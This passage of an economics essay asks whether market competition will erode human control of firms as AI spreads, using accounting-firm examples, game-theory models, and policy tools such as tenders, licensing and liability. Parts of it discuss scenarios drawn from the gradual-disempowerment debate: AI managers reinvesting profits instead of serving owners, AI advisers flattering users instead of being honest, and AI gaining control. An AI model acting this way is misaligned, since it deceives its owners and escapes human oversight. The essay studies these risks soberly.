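In Alchian's example, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads they picked at random, and only one road has petrol stations. Soon the only travellers still moving are on that road, and they look like good planners. If the petrol supplies move to another road, the pattern of travel changes, although no traveller has changed course. In Alchian's terms, the environment has "adopted" the survivors, who did not adapt to it.

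Alchian also warned against mistaking luck for skill. If a million pairs of Parisians tossed coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stopped as soon as its scores were level again, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years. By the same reasoning, if thousands of AI-native firms open without human review and a few thrive for years, their success is weak evidence about whether review is worth having.

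Milton Friedman argued in 1953, in a passage quoted in *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization*, that businesses may act from habit or by chance, but those that happen to act as if they were maximizing their returns will prosper and the rest will lose resources. If Friedman was right, human control of businesses will last only where it maximizes profit.

*Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (Winter 1964) asked what conditions this claim requires, and they turned out to be demanding. In a later model by Nelson and Winter, profit maximizers take over because they have the most earnings to reinvest, but the model assumes fixed prices and the same technology for every firm. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley 2007) reviews what happens without such assumptions. When prices respond to the growth of firms, a firm's relative profitability depends on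 which other firms have grown. The market may then never settle, and inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones.

Blume and Easley also describe a result by Dutta and Radner (1999) that a firm that serves its owners best, by maximizing the expected value of their dividends, isn't the most likely to survive. It pays out so much that a long enough run of losses will bankrupt it, and a firm that pays its owners less can last longer.

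Efficiency and profit can also differ because of prices. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, studied industries where they could observe each producer's prices and quantities separately. Producers that produced more from the same inputs tended to charge less. Efficiency and demand both affected survival. Earlier studies, which measured productivity by revenue, had mixed up the two effects and understated both.

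Suppose the two accounting firms have the same staff and computers. The firm with the sign-off prepares 60 sets of accounts a month at $1,000 each, and its rival prepares 100 at $600. The rival is 67 per cent more efficient, but both firms take in $60,000. As long as 60 clients will pay the higher price for the sign-off, the rival's efficiency gives it no advantage in revenue.

### What human control is worth to a firm

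Clients have a reason to pay for the sign-off if mistakes are expensive enough. Suppose the AI makes a serious mistake in 2 per cent of monthly accounts and the reviewer catches 80 per cent of these. Review then prevents 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.016 serious mistakes per set of accounts. At $400 a set, review pays for itself if a serious mistake costs more than $400 / 0.016 = $25,000.

This calculation assumes that the client bears the whole loss. If banks and suppliers bear 60 per cent of it, a mistake has to cost $62,500 before the client will choose review. A court could bring the threshold back down to $25,000 by making accountants compensate the banks and suppliers, provided accountants passed that cost on in their fees. An insurer could eliminate the rival's price advantage by charging an extra $400 a month to cover unsigned accounts. Both measures would reward accountability, which selection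 should favour according to inertia theory.

Better AI weakens the commercial case for checking any particular task. If serious mistakes fell to 0.2 per cent of accounts, a mistake would have to cost the client $250,000 to justify the same review. Firms may respond by letting AI make larger decisions, where mistakes cost more and review is worth paying for again.

Human judgment may also have benefits that a count of mistakes doesn't capture. Logothetis's *AI risks turning organizations into self-serving organisms if humans removed* describes a study by Constantiou, Joshi and Stelmaszak of organizations that let digital systems interpret the world around them. The researchers expect these organizations to become more efficient and precise, but their members may fail to notice that conditions have changed or that they are trusting the systems too much. The study is theoretical and doesn't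 measure how often this happens.

If the theory is right, firms without human judgment will do better in ordinary years and much worse in occasional bad ones. For example, an unreviewed firm might grow by 12 per cent in an ordinary year but have a 5 per cent chance each year of an unnoticed fault that costs it 80 per cent of its business. A reviewed firm grows by 5 per cent every year. The unreviewed firm's average growth is higher, at 0.95 × 12 − 0.05 × 80 = 7.4 per cent. But losses compound, so its typical growth over the long run is only

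1.12^0.95 × 0.2^0.05 − 1 = 2.8 per cent a year.

Which kind of firm takes over the market depends on whether the faults happen at the same time. If faults hit different firms in different years, the lucky firms more than make up for the unlucky ones, so unreviewed firms as a group grow by 7.4 per cent a year and take over, even though most of them individually fall behind. If the unreviewed firms all rent the same AI model and fail together, the group grows by about 2.8 per cent a year over the long run, and the reviewed firms take over.

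However, there is a 36 per cent chance that no fault will occur in 20 years, by which time the unreviewed firms would be 9.6 times their original size and the reviewed firms 2.7 times. Many reviewed firms would probably have closed or dropped review before the first fault made the benefit of review clear.

The covariance between human control and fitness therefore probably differs between industries. It is most likely negative where mistakes cost little or harm outsiders, and positive where mistakes cost a lot and the firm or its customers bear the loss. Pilot, which sells bookkeeping both with and without human review, seems to expect demand for both.

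### Who decides what the market rewards

A selection criterion is the property that an environment in fact rewards with survival and growth. Sometimes people set it deliberately, and sometimes it results from many separate choices without anyone having set it. Either can happen whether an industry changes by adaptation or by selection, which gives four cases:

| | People set the criterion | No one sets the criterion |
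|---|---|---|
| **Adaptation** | Partners reform their firm by their own standards | Partners drop the sign-off for fear of bankruptcy |
| **Selection** | A city's tender favours firms with the sign-off | Firms with the sign-off close in an unregulated shakeout |

The partners of a comfortably profitable firm can choose freely whether AI should approve routine accounts. They can discuss the change, try it with a few clients, and go back if they dislike the results. They can steer the firm this way because, as Alchian pointed out, survival requires only positive profits. The firm can spend whatever it earns beyond that on things the partners value. If a rival then halves its prices, keeping a human sign-off that the firm could easily afford a year earlier may bankrupt it.

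Partners who drop the sign-off because they fear bankruptcy are adapting to market pressure but doing little steering. They may have other options, such as merging or looking for clients who still want a person to do the work.

A public tender can favour firms that keep human review. Suppose a city needs accounts for its schools and scores bids out of 100, with 70 points for price and 30 for human review. The lowest bid gets all 70 points for price, and higher bids get proportionally fewer. A firm with human sign-off bids $1,000 and scores 42 + 30 = 72, while a rival without it bids $600 and scores 70. The firm with sign-off wins and grows, although neither firm has changed, so the city's officials have steered the industry entirely through selection.

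The outcome depends heavily on the details of the tender. With 75 points for price and 25 for review, the rival would win by 75 to 70. The rival could also pay somebody $20 a month per school to click "approve" on every set of accounts. If the city counted that as human review, it would be rewarding a click, whatever its officials had intended, and the rival would win under the original rules by 100 to 73.

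People also take part in every step of an unregulated shakeout, since each client chooses an accountant, but nobody gets to choose whether the trade as a whole keeps human sign-off. The outcome may still be good. When the least productive car repair shops closed in the late 1980s and early 1990s, drivers probably benefited, though nobody had planned it. The danger is that nobody could have corrected the outcome if it had been bad.

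Adaptation can therefore leave people with almost no choice, and people can use selection to carry out a decision. How much control people keep also depends on whether those who set a selection criterion can maintain it. In Critch's version with strict regulators, governments set rules for companies, but competition among countries then puts the governments with the strictest rules at a disadvantage.

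### Managers, workers, consumers and citizens

Once AI can do their jobs, workers lose the influence that comes from being needed, whether their employer automates or closes.

Managers could lose influence to the software that advises them, as they do in Critch's story. But whoever remains at the top might control the company more tightly than any manager does now. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Patel imagines copies of an AI chief executive replacing all 30,000 of Google's middle managers, so that everyone in the company works only towards its profits. A single AI would then direct the whole company.

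Consumers have influence in proportion to what they spend. The companies in the production web sell a great deal to one another, so consumers' wishes affect a smaller part of what the companies make.

Citizens can set selection criteria through the governments they elect. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, doubts that this will last. In an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, he argued that democracy spread because countries that educated people and gave them political power had more productive economies and better armies. If AI can do the work and the fighting, that advantage disappears.

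Duvenaud expects politicians to keep promising human oversight but to find that competition makes it unworkable. People would still vote, but for policies that no government could carry out. Governments might also restrict protest, because a state could struggle to function if 30 or 40 per cent of its people had no job and had time to block roads. The forecast is based on a reading of history and assumes that competition between states will be strong enough to outweigh what voters want.

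### Owners, and AI that gives honest advice

Gradual disempowerment is hardest to explain for people who own capital. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), an essay responding to Kulveit and colleagues, argues that these people will keep their income even if human work becomes worthless. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If AI systems do earn wages, competition among copies should push those wages down to roughly the cost of running the systems, leaving them nothing to save. If they earn more than that, governments can tax the income at over 50 per cent and give the money to people.

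The essay also questions whether competition would lead to AI systems owning property. An owner can tell an AI to make as much money as possible, never check on it, and spend the profits. That firm would be just as competitive as one without a human owner. People could therefore make almost none of the decisions inside any firm and still decide how to use the profits. This is a gap in the argument from competition, which explains why owners would stop supervising their firms but not why they would stop benefiting from them.

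Kulveit replied in a comment on the essay that both ownership and taxes depend on the state to enforce them, so people would rely on the state more than they do now. Another commenter explained that a worker who loses all their savings can still earn a living, but a pensioner who loses their pension may starve.

Ownership can also become a formality. Kulveit's example is Britain's tax authority, which still collects money in the king's name although the king has almost no say in how it is spent. Duvenaud points to the English aristocrats before the Industrial Revolution. They owned the land, had the political connections and often knew the entrepreneurs, but they mostly missed out on the wealth that industry created.

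Neither analogy fits perfectly. One commenter objected that English kings lost their power through civil war and revolution, and that Charles I was executed. That looks more like a seizure of power than a gradual loss. The aristocracy is a better match for market selection, because new industries outgrew the old estates without confiscating them. But the new wealth went to other people, so the example shows that one group of owners can lose its position, not that all owners can. Duvenaud concedes that there is no "slam-dunk story" for why people couldn't go on collecting a small share of the economy's income forever.

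Patel worries that the AI managers of an automated firm would know everything about it, while outside shareholders would still know "roughly nothing". If a company with 1,000 AI bookkeeping services reported a profit of $10 million, its owners couldn't tell whether it could have made $14 million. Competition would punish managers who wasted the difference, but not those who reinvested it in growth that never benefited the owners.

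Dutta and Radner's result suggests that selection might even favour such managers, since firms that pay out less can survive longer. But the effect could be slow. If one firm reinvests everything and grows by 10 per cent a year, and another pays dividends and grows by 7 per cent, the second firm's size relative to the first halves in about 25 years. Attentive owners would have time to replace their managers, if they could still understand what the managers were doing.

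*The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* rejects the assumption that every AI will have an owner in control of it. It predicts that many people will set AI systems free on purpose, and that others will give up control because an AI pursues a goal more effectively without interference. But an AI would not own what it earned just because people stopped supervising it, so this reply depends mostly on people choosing to release AI systems or on the law allowing those systems to hold property.

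*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also objects that there is no good reason to expect all the leaders in AI to stay on a course that will cost them their power. Dozens of people control the few countries and companies that lead the field, and they deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier to sustain. If alignment works, they will also have AI advisers who truthfully warn them of that loss. The essay adds that handing decisions to well-aligned AI might give people more effective control over events, because people are often selfish and incompetent.

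Kulveit doubts that dozens of people control a state or a large company in this sense. The person nominally in charge often serves the institution more than directs it, and an institution's AI would probably serve the institution too. If a government's AI answered personally to the president instead, the country would be moving from republic towards dictatorship. One of Kulveit's co-authors suggested that leaders might understand the warning and still accept a deal in which they stay rich and powerful for a hundred years and AI takes over afterwards. The more leaders accepted, the harder it would be for the others to compete without doing the same.

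The market might also stop supplying honest AI advisers, a possibility the essay raises while trying to make the best case for the thesis. Customers may prefer AI that flatters them, and honest answers about AI's effects could embarrass the companies that sell it, so honest products might lose out. Selection would then remove the warning that the objection relies on. The essay argues that this is not very likely, because AI has to be truthful wherever people can check its answers, and that truthfulness may carry over to other questions. AI companies could also keep honest models for their own use.

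### Power for a few, or for nobody

Even if all these objections hold, they show only that people who own a great deal or hold high office would keep their power. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that market competition could leave power with a small elite and take it from everyone else, even if no one in that elite set out to seize it. It considers this far more plausible than everyone losing power. Its rough guess is that all humans losing power despite solved alignment is a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

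The share of decisions made by people can be the same in each of these outcomes. People might make 64 per cent of the important decisions in an accounting industry with 10,000 partners, and still make 64 per cent after ten owners had replaced all the partners. Measuring human control properly would therefore require counting the people who decide as well as the decisions.

A bookkeeper who has lost their job and influence may at first notice little difference between an economy run by ten people and one run by nobody. But the ten people could still choose to restore human review, and others could try to persuade them, outvote them or break up their companies. An economy run by nobody would have no such people to persuade. Competition alone is a stronger reason to expect power to concentrate in a few people than to expect humans to lose it completely. Complete loss would also require ownership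 to become a formality or AI systems to stop serving their owners.

The argument that only a few people need to cooperate applies to governments and the leading AI companies, but not to an industry with thousands of accounting firms. Even if honest AI advisers warned every partner that human sign-off was about to disappear, any firm that kept it while the others dropped it would still lose clients.

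## Whether competing organizations can agree to restrain selection

If any accounting firm will lose clients by being the only one to keep human sign-off, the obvious answer is for all the firms to agree to keep it. Market selection is a process, so people can't bargain with it, only with the parties it acts on: rival firms, the investors who fund them, and the founders who may start new ones.

An agreement to keep the sign-off will last only if members can tell when a firm has stopped reading the accounts it signs and can make that firm worse off than if it had complied. The agreement must also bind new firms that never signed it.

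### A model in which every firm automates too much

*The AI Layoff Trap* presents an economic model of why firms might replace workers with AI even when this leaves every firm worse off. The model is about jobs rather than human control, but the bargaining problem is similar.

The players are *N* identical firms that sell the same product. Each has *L* jobs, all done by people at first, and chooses once, at the same time as the others, what fraction *α* to automate. Automating a job saves *s*, the wage minus the cost of the AI. Each further job is harder to automate than the last, and *k* measures how quickly the difficulty grows. Workers who lose their jobs have less to spend, so each automated job also removes an amount *ℓ* from the industry's sales. This amount is the wage, times the part of it that workers don't recover from new jobs or benefits, times the share of their income that they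 spend on the industry's product. A firm's profit is

profit without automation + *L* × (*s* × *α* − *ℓ* × mean(*α*) − *k* × *α*² / 2)

The firms split sales equally, so a firm that automates a job keeps the whole saving but bears only *ℓ* / *N* of the lost sales. Its most profitable choice, within the limits of 0 and 1, is

*α* = (*s* − *ℓ* / *N*) / *k*

Rivals' choices don't appear in this formula, so automating at this rate is a dominant strategy, meaning that it is the most profitable choice whatever the others do. The shared rate that would maximize the firms' joint profit is lower, at (*s* − *ℓ*) / *k*. With the paper's illustrative values (seven firms, *s* = 0.7 and *ℓ* = 0.35 of a wage, *k* = 1), each firm automates 65 per cent of its jobs, although all seven would earn more if they each automated 35 per cent.

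The conflict is easiest to see with two firms and no difficulty in automating. Suppose a job costs $50,000 a year with a person and $30,000 with AI, and each automated job removes $30,000 from the industry's sales. For one job at each firm, yearly profits change as follows:

| | B keeps its worker | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its worker** | A: 0; B: 0 | A: −$15,000; B: +$5,000 |
| **A automates** | A: +$5,000; B: −$15,000 | A: −$10,000; B: −$10,000 |

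This is a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever B does, A is $5,000 better off if it automates, so both do and both lose $10,000. Talking doesn't help, because A would automate even if it were certain that B would keep its word.

Partial agreements do little better. In the seven-firm example, full cooperation raises each firm's profit by 6.1 per cent of its original wage bill, compared with 1.6 per cent when no firms cooperate. If one firm leaves and the other six keep maximizing their joint profit, the six gain 4.8 per cent each and the firm that left gains 9.1 per cent. By the paper's formulas, a member of any coalition of four or more would earn more by leaving. A coalition of three would cut average automation only from 65 to 61 per cent.

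*The AI Layoff Trap* adds practical obstacles to an agreement: rivals can't observe how much a firm has automated, and no single firm causes enough of the lost sales to make negotiating worthwhile.

Most of the remedies the paper examines also fail. A universal basic income leaves the incentive to automate unchanged, because people receive it whether or not a firm automates. A tax on profits leaves it unchanged too, because the choice that maximizes profit also maximizes what remains after a fixed percentage is taken. Retraining helps by restoring some of the lost income. Giving workers shares in their firms also helps a little, but even if workers received all the profits, the seven firms would still automate about 61 per cent of their jobs. Only a tax on each automated job, which a government would have to collect, closes the gap completely. The tax has to equal the loss that automating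 the job imposes on other firms, *ℓ* × (1 − 1 / *N*). In the two-firm example this is $15,000, far more than the $5,000 that A gains by automating.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The model depends on workers being important customers of their own industry. Bookkeepers spend almost nothing on accounting, so *ℓ* is close to zero in their trade, and accounting firms would gain little from restraint even if they all agreed to it. The loss would fall on the shops and landlords where bookkeepers spend their wages. The paper argues that the problem would be larger in a model with many industries, which seems right, but then millions of firms would have to agree. An agreement to keep human sign-off would face the same difficulty, because banks and suppliers would bear much of the harm from losing it.

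Because the firms are identical, they all make the same choice and keep the same market shares. The basic model therefore contains no selection, only adaptation under pressure, and it can't show restrained firms shrinking. The paper considers AI that also raises output, which tempts each firm to automate more to take sales from the others, but since they all do it, none gains share. Differences between firms could make restraint easier in one respect. By the model's logic, a firm with half of the market bears half of the lost sales, so it would automate about 53 per cent of its jobs instead of 65.

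The assumption of a single period matters more, since it leaves no later occasion on which to punish anyone.

### Firms that meet again

Suppose A and B face the choice in the table every year. A announces that it will keep its worker as long as B does, and will automate for good if B ever automates. If B breaks the agreement, it gains $5,000 in the first year and loses $10,000 in every later year. B will comply if it values a dollar next year at more than

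5,000 / (5,000 + 10,000) = 0.33

of a dollar today, which most firms do. A's threat is also believable. Once B has automated, A loses $15,000 by holding back and only $10,000 by following.

With ten firms, one that breaks the agreement bears only a tenth of the lost sales, so it gains $17,000, and the threshold rises to 17 / 27 = 0.63. Firms that value next year's money at 0.9 of this year's would still comply if they expected the agreement to matter for long. But if they see a 40 per cent chance each year that new technology will make it irrelevant, they value next year's gains from the agreement at only 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 of this year's. That is below the threshold for ten firms, so they would break the agreement, though two firms would still keep it.

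Slow detection has a similar effect. Even without that uncertainty, an agreement among the ten firms fails if a breach can stay hidden for more than about four years, compared with about ten years for an agreement between the two firms.

Punishment can deter a breach as long as the firm expects to end up worse off, even though, as *The AI Layoff Trap* objects, it can't undo an investment already made. The objection is stronger if the breach permanently wins clients from the other firm, because that gain outlasts the punishment. Repetition makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it. If A and B each expect the other to automate, both will do so every year, and that outcome is just as stable as restraint.

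Harré discusses a simpler strategy called tit-for-tat, in which each player copies the other's previous move. It needs no central authority, and players have to remember only one round. In an industry with hundreds of firms, though, a firm that drops its own sign-off to punish one cheat also hurts all the firms that complied.

### Ostrom's conditions and graduated sanctions

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how communities manage shared resources, such as fisheries, without exhausting them. For accounting firms, the shared resource might be the trust that banks place in accounts, which each badly checked set uses up a little. Harré lists eight conditions that Ostrom found behind lasting arrangements, and the table applies them to an association of firms that have agreed to keep the sign-off:

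| Ostrom's condition | The accounting association |
|---|---|
| Clear limits on who may use the resource | Weak: anyone can rent the software and open a firm |
| Rules that fit local needs | Possible: very simple accounts could be exempt |
| A say in the rules for those they affect | Firms can vote, but banks and suppliers probably can't |
| Monitors who answer to the users | Possible: inspectors could check how long reviewers spend |
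| Sanctions that grow with the offence | Possible: a warning, then fines, then expulsion |
| Quick, cheap settlement of disputes | Possible, through arbitration |
| Authorities that respect self-government | Doubtful, if competition law forbids the agreement |
| Several layers of organization in large systems | Possible: local groups within a national body |

The association can arrange most of this by itself. The two conditions it can't meet alone concern outsiders and the law.

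Harré illustrates the sanctions with a prisoner's dilemma. Two players who cooperate get one year in jail each, and two who defect get two years each. If only one defects, that player goes free and the other gets three years. Defecting therefore always saves a year. An institution then lengthens a defector's sentence in proportion to the defections on that player's record. If the penalty is 0.4 years per defection, a player with one on record still gains by defecting, but a player with three faces an extra 1.2 years and does better to cooperate whatever the other player does. Harré suggests letting old offences fade, so that a few mistakes don't count against a player forever.

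Harré also expects players who plan ahead, especially AI systems, to avoid even the first, lightly punished offences. This is plausible if the game lasts a long time and each offence gains the player little. A small first fine would not deter a firm that could win a third of the market by dropping its sign-off once.

Enforcement also has costs, so the agreement is itself under selection. In Harré's model, sets of rules compete, and those that cost too much for what they achieve die out. If inspections cost the association's members $50 per set of accounts, outsiders gain another $50 of price advantage.

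Harré's most successful case is ICANN, the body that has coordinated the internet's domain names since 1998. Governments, companies and civil society help make its rules, and its community can remove board members. But ICANN has an advantage over the accountants' association, because a website outside the shared system would be very hard to find, while a client who hires an accountant outside the association may notice only the lower price.

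### Firms that never signed

Suppose members of the association hold 90 per cent of the market and grow by 5 per cent a year, while outsiders start with 10 per cent and grow faster. The outsiders draw level after ln(90 / 10) / ln(1.25 / 1.05) = 12.6 years if they grow by 25 per cent. The table adds other growth rates and a nearly complete agreement:

| Outsiders' yearly growth | Members start with 90% | Members start with 99% |
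|---|---|---|
| 15% | 24.2 years | 50.5 years |
| 25% | 12.6 years | 26.4 years |
| 100% | 3.4 years | 7.1 years |

Signing up nine tenths of the remaining outsiders roughly doubles the time before the members' share falls to half. This is worth doing, but it adds less than four years if the outsiders double every year. The members may also be slow to notice that they are losing share, because their own business grows by 85 per cent over the 12.6 years it takes for their share to fall to half.

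These figures hold only if every member stays. If firms with a tenth of the members' business left each year and stopped reviewing accounts, outsiders growing by 25 per cent would overtake the association in the fourth year.

Private parties can sometimes bind firms that never joined an agreement. If every insurer refused to cover firms with unsigned accounts, a new firm would need the sign-off whether or not it had joined. But insurers compete too, and one could make money by covering the firms that the others reject. Investors could also help. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, an investor who owned all seven firms would want them to automate 35 per cent of their jobs, since that maximizes their joint profit. But a founder with money from elsewhere could still undercut them.

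### The AI companies' attempt

Agreement should be easier among the leading AI companies than among accountants, because there are few of them and they watch one another closely. In September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that these companies improve their models more slowly. Anthropic, which Amodei runs, immediately committed to the first step, which is to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's so that they can detect whether the company breaks its commitments. The second step, common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, needs the whole industry to take part, and Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination would require government support for legal reasons.

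A legal challenge came within a week. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that subscribers to AI services sued the four companies after leaders of the other three publicly agreed with the essay. The subscribers claim that a joint slowdown breaks antitrust law and makes their subscriptions worth less. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself or, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), to companies asking the government for regulation. If they are right about the law, a company can slow down alone and lose ground to its competitors, but companies can't agree to slow down together, even though that kind of restraint might last. Accountants who agreed with each other to keep the sign-off and its $1,000 fee could face the same complaint.

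Rivals may suspect a proposal to slow down, even a sincere one, because a slowdown can protect whoever is ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should police itself and notes that Anthropic was winning the AI race when Amodei proposed to slow it.

At the end of September, six AI companies signed an accord at the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Audits could reveal breaches, but the accord is voluntary and creates no binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes part of its terms as "police yourselves". Companies that didn't sign have made no commitments under the accord.

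### A firm that binds itself

A firm can also restrain itself without waiting for others. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October to sell shares to the public, describes an unusually elaborate attempt. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the board.

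The seven co-founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1 per cent of the vote on most other matters. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that issuing new stock can't dilute this share. Public shareholders therefore can't outvote the founders on these matters, however many shares they buy. The founders' share lapses if the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The trust's share has no end date, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

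This structure protects Anthropic's aims from its shareholders. In the terms of inertia theory, it is designed to make a core feature hard to change. But a firm that can't adapt its aims to the market is still exposed to selection. Suppose a firm's charter fully prevents shareholders from changing its aims. If the firm starts with 30 per cent of a market and grows by 20 per cent a year while its rivals grow by 40, its share falls to 17 per cent after five years.

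A charter also can't make investors supply money. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion and its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, so the company will have to earn or raise several times what it has. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also says in the filing that it will lose to its rivals unless its AI helps to build better AI, and that, apart from admitting evaluators, it won't slow down alone. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced further voluntary steps and proposed legislation to cover the whole industry.

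Protecting founders from shareholders doesn't in itself seem to hurt a company's performance. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter in which technology companies that went public with several classes of stock beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with one class trailed by 2.4 points. However, the companies that can insist on such terms are probably the most promising ones, and few of them used their freedom to hold back a product.

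### When a restrained firm survives

A firm with loyal customers can exercise some restraint and stay in business. If an accounting firm has 60 per cent of the market and a third of its clients would never leave, it can keep 20 per cent however cheap its rivals become. But even loyal clients retire or close. If 8 per cent do so each year and new businesses all choose a cheaper firm, the loyal group halves in about eight years.

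A technical lead also lets a company restrain itself for a while before rivals catch up. A company that is six months ahead and whose restraint slows its progress by a tenth loses 1.2 months of its lead each year, so the lead lasts five years. If restraint halves its pace, the lead lasts one year. A lead can last longer only if it comes from something that restraint doesn't slow, such as a patent or data that rivals can't get.

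Restraint might even help a company recruit. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which recruits who chose Anthropic for a responsible practice tell the companies they turned down why, and those companies then take an interest in it. Customers sometimes have a similar effect. If this works as described, restraint spreads by imitation and the restrained firm loses less ground to competitors. Amodei has an obvious interest in the claim and offers recollections instead of data, but the mechanism is plausible where skilled staff are scarce. It should work best for practices that cost less than the recruits are worth, such as publishing safety research, and much less well for giving up a large part of the market. Amodei also says it works better for the leading company, and admits that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

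## Whether public rules can redirect selection

A government can require a human sign-off from every firm that prepares accounts, including future ones, whereas an association of accounting firms can bind only its members. Better firms would still displace worse ones under such a rule, but a firm could no longer win clients by dropping the sign-off. In Price's equation, the rule would change the covariance between a firm's fitness and the share of its decisions that people make.

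A government can decide who may open a firm, what happens to firms that do harm or run out of money, who gets resources such as computing power and public contracts, and what firms must pay or do when they use AI instead of people. American railroads provide some of the best historical evidence on whether such policies change which organizations exist.

### Three policies and 318 railroads

Massachusetts chartered 318 railroads between 1825 and 1922 and kept unusually complete records of them. Dobbin and Dowd (1997), in *How Policy Shapes Competition*, used the records to test how public policy affected the number of new railroads. A later chapter by Dowd and Dobbin, *Origins of the myth of neo-liberalism*, extends the comparison to acquisitions:

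| Period | Policy | New railroads | Acquisitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1825–1870 | Governments help to finance railroads | More | Few |
| 1871–1897 | Governments accept cartels, which fix prices or share out traffic | More | Few |
| After 1897 | Courts enforce antitrust law | Almost none | Many |

Public money gave railroad founders more resources, and cartels protected newcomers from price wars with established railroads. Antitrust law restored price competition, which discouraged founders. Dobbin and Dowd found the effects that organizational ecologists expect only after they accounted for policy. A forecast of how many AI-native firms will open could therefore be badly wrong if it ignores the law.

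Each policy held in only one period, so something else that changed at the same time could explain part of the result. For example, Massachusetts already had more than 2,000 miles of track by 1865, and there may have been few good routes left by 1897. The researchers controlled for demand, profitability and other factors, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The economics of railroads are less likely to have dictated the policies. Dobbin (1995), in *Railroads*, points out that Britain was legalizing cartels while the United States was outlawing them.

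The first period also shows how public selection can fail. State governments supplied 40 per cent of railroad capital in the 1830s and 1840s, mainly to attract trade, and cared much less about whether the railroads themselves would make money. The number of charters in Massachusetts rose from 3 in the 1820s to 34 in the 1830s and 78 in the 1840s, but 49 railroads failed in the 1840s. In New York, one company collected promises of $5.7 million from fifty towns and built a zigzag line that connected them but served no major city.

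Some promoters diverted public money to themselves. More than a dozen states defaulted on their commitments to railroad investors, and by 1870 fourteen states had amended their constitutions to ban public investment in private companies. The governments had changed which railroads opened, but the new selection criterion was a promoter's ability to raise public money.

### Who may open a firm

A licence to prepare accounts could require a named, qualified person to take responsibility for every set of accounts. The rival in the opening example would then have needed such a person before it took its first client. Lawmakers can also refuse to let AI systems own companies, so that every firm has human owners who are entitled to its profits and subject to court orders.

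A flat licence fee is a heavier burden on small firms than on large ones. If the fee is $60,000 a year, a firm with 20 clients pays $3,000 per client, a quarter of the $12,000 a year that each client pays for signed accounts, while a firm with 2,000 clients pays $30 per client. If the largest firms also rely most on AI, a flat fee would favour firms with less human control. A fee proportional to sales would avoid this.

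Naming a responsible person can easily become a formality. An accountant who works 160 hours a month and answers for 2,000 sets of accounts has less than five minutes for each. A limit on how many sets one person may sign would help, though it wouldn't prove that anyone had read them.

A government could also license AI models instead of the firms that rent them. In the earlier example, three models served a whole accounting industry, and one change to a default setting affected half of the market. A public rule about default settings could have the same reach.

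The United States has come close to licensing AI models, but out of concern about their hacking abilities rather than to protect human control of firms. On June 2, 2026, an executive order called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to the most capable models before release, and stated that it created no licensing requirement. Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which forced the company to withdraw them from the public until July. At the government's request, OpenAI then limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners until the administration agreed to a broad release.

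The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes that the framework is voluntary in name only. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also describes it as licensing in practice. The administration reportedly finished the framework in August but did not publish it. In October, Conner, who also wrote the Center's analysis, noted in Lawfare that it was still unknown, among other things, which models the framework covers (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026). In early November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release details.

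Secret rules may favour companies with political connections, because a company can't build a model to meet a standard it has never seen, but it can try to stay on good terms with the officials who approve models. The Center for American Progress gives the hypothetical case of a president who holds back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family has invested.

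### What happens when a firm fails

Liability law determines how much of the damage it causes a firm has to pay for. Suppose an accounting firm without review has a 1 per cent chance each year of an error that costs banks and suppliers $5 million. Review would prevent 80 per cent of such errors and cost $30,000 a year. If the firm had to pay for all the damage, review would save it an average of 0.8 × 0.01 × $5 million = $40,000 a year, which is more than the review would cost.

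But if the firm owns only $500,000, it can't pay more than that, and review saves it only $4,000 a year. An owner could also divide a large firm into many small companies to limit liability. Compulsory insurance for the full $5 million would restore the incentive to review, as long as insurers charged less to firms that actually reviewed their accounts. Harré lists liability for companies that deploy AI as a possible tool, but doesn't discuss firms that are too poor to pay.

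A government rescue can reverse the effect of failure on selection. In an earlier example, rare faults in a shared AI model destroyed 80 per cent of unreviewed firms' business, which held their long-run growth to 2.8 per cent a year and let reviewed firms, at 5 per cent, take over. If a rescue limits the loss to 20 per cent, the unreviewed firms' long-run growth becomes

1.12^0.95 × 0.8^0.05 − 1 = 10.1 per cent a year,

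and they take over instead.

A government is most likely to rescue firms that fail together, because thousands of clients would lose their accountants at once. A rescue would weaken market selection, but the government could limit the damage by paying for the clients' accounting while letting the firms' owners lose their money.

### Capital, computing power and electricity

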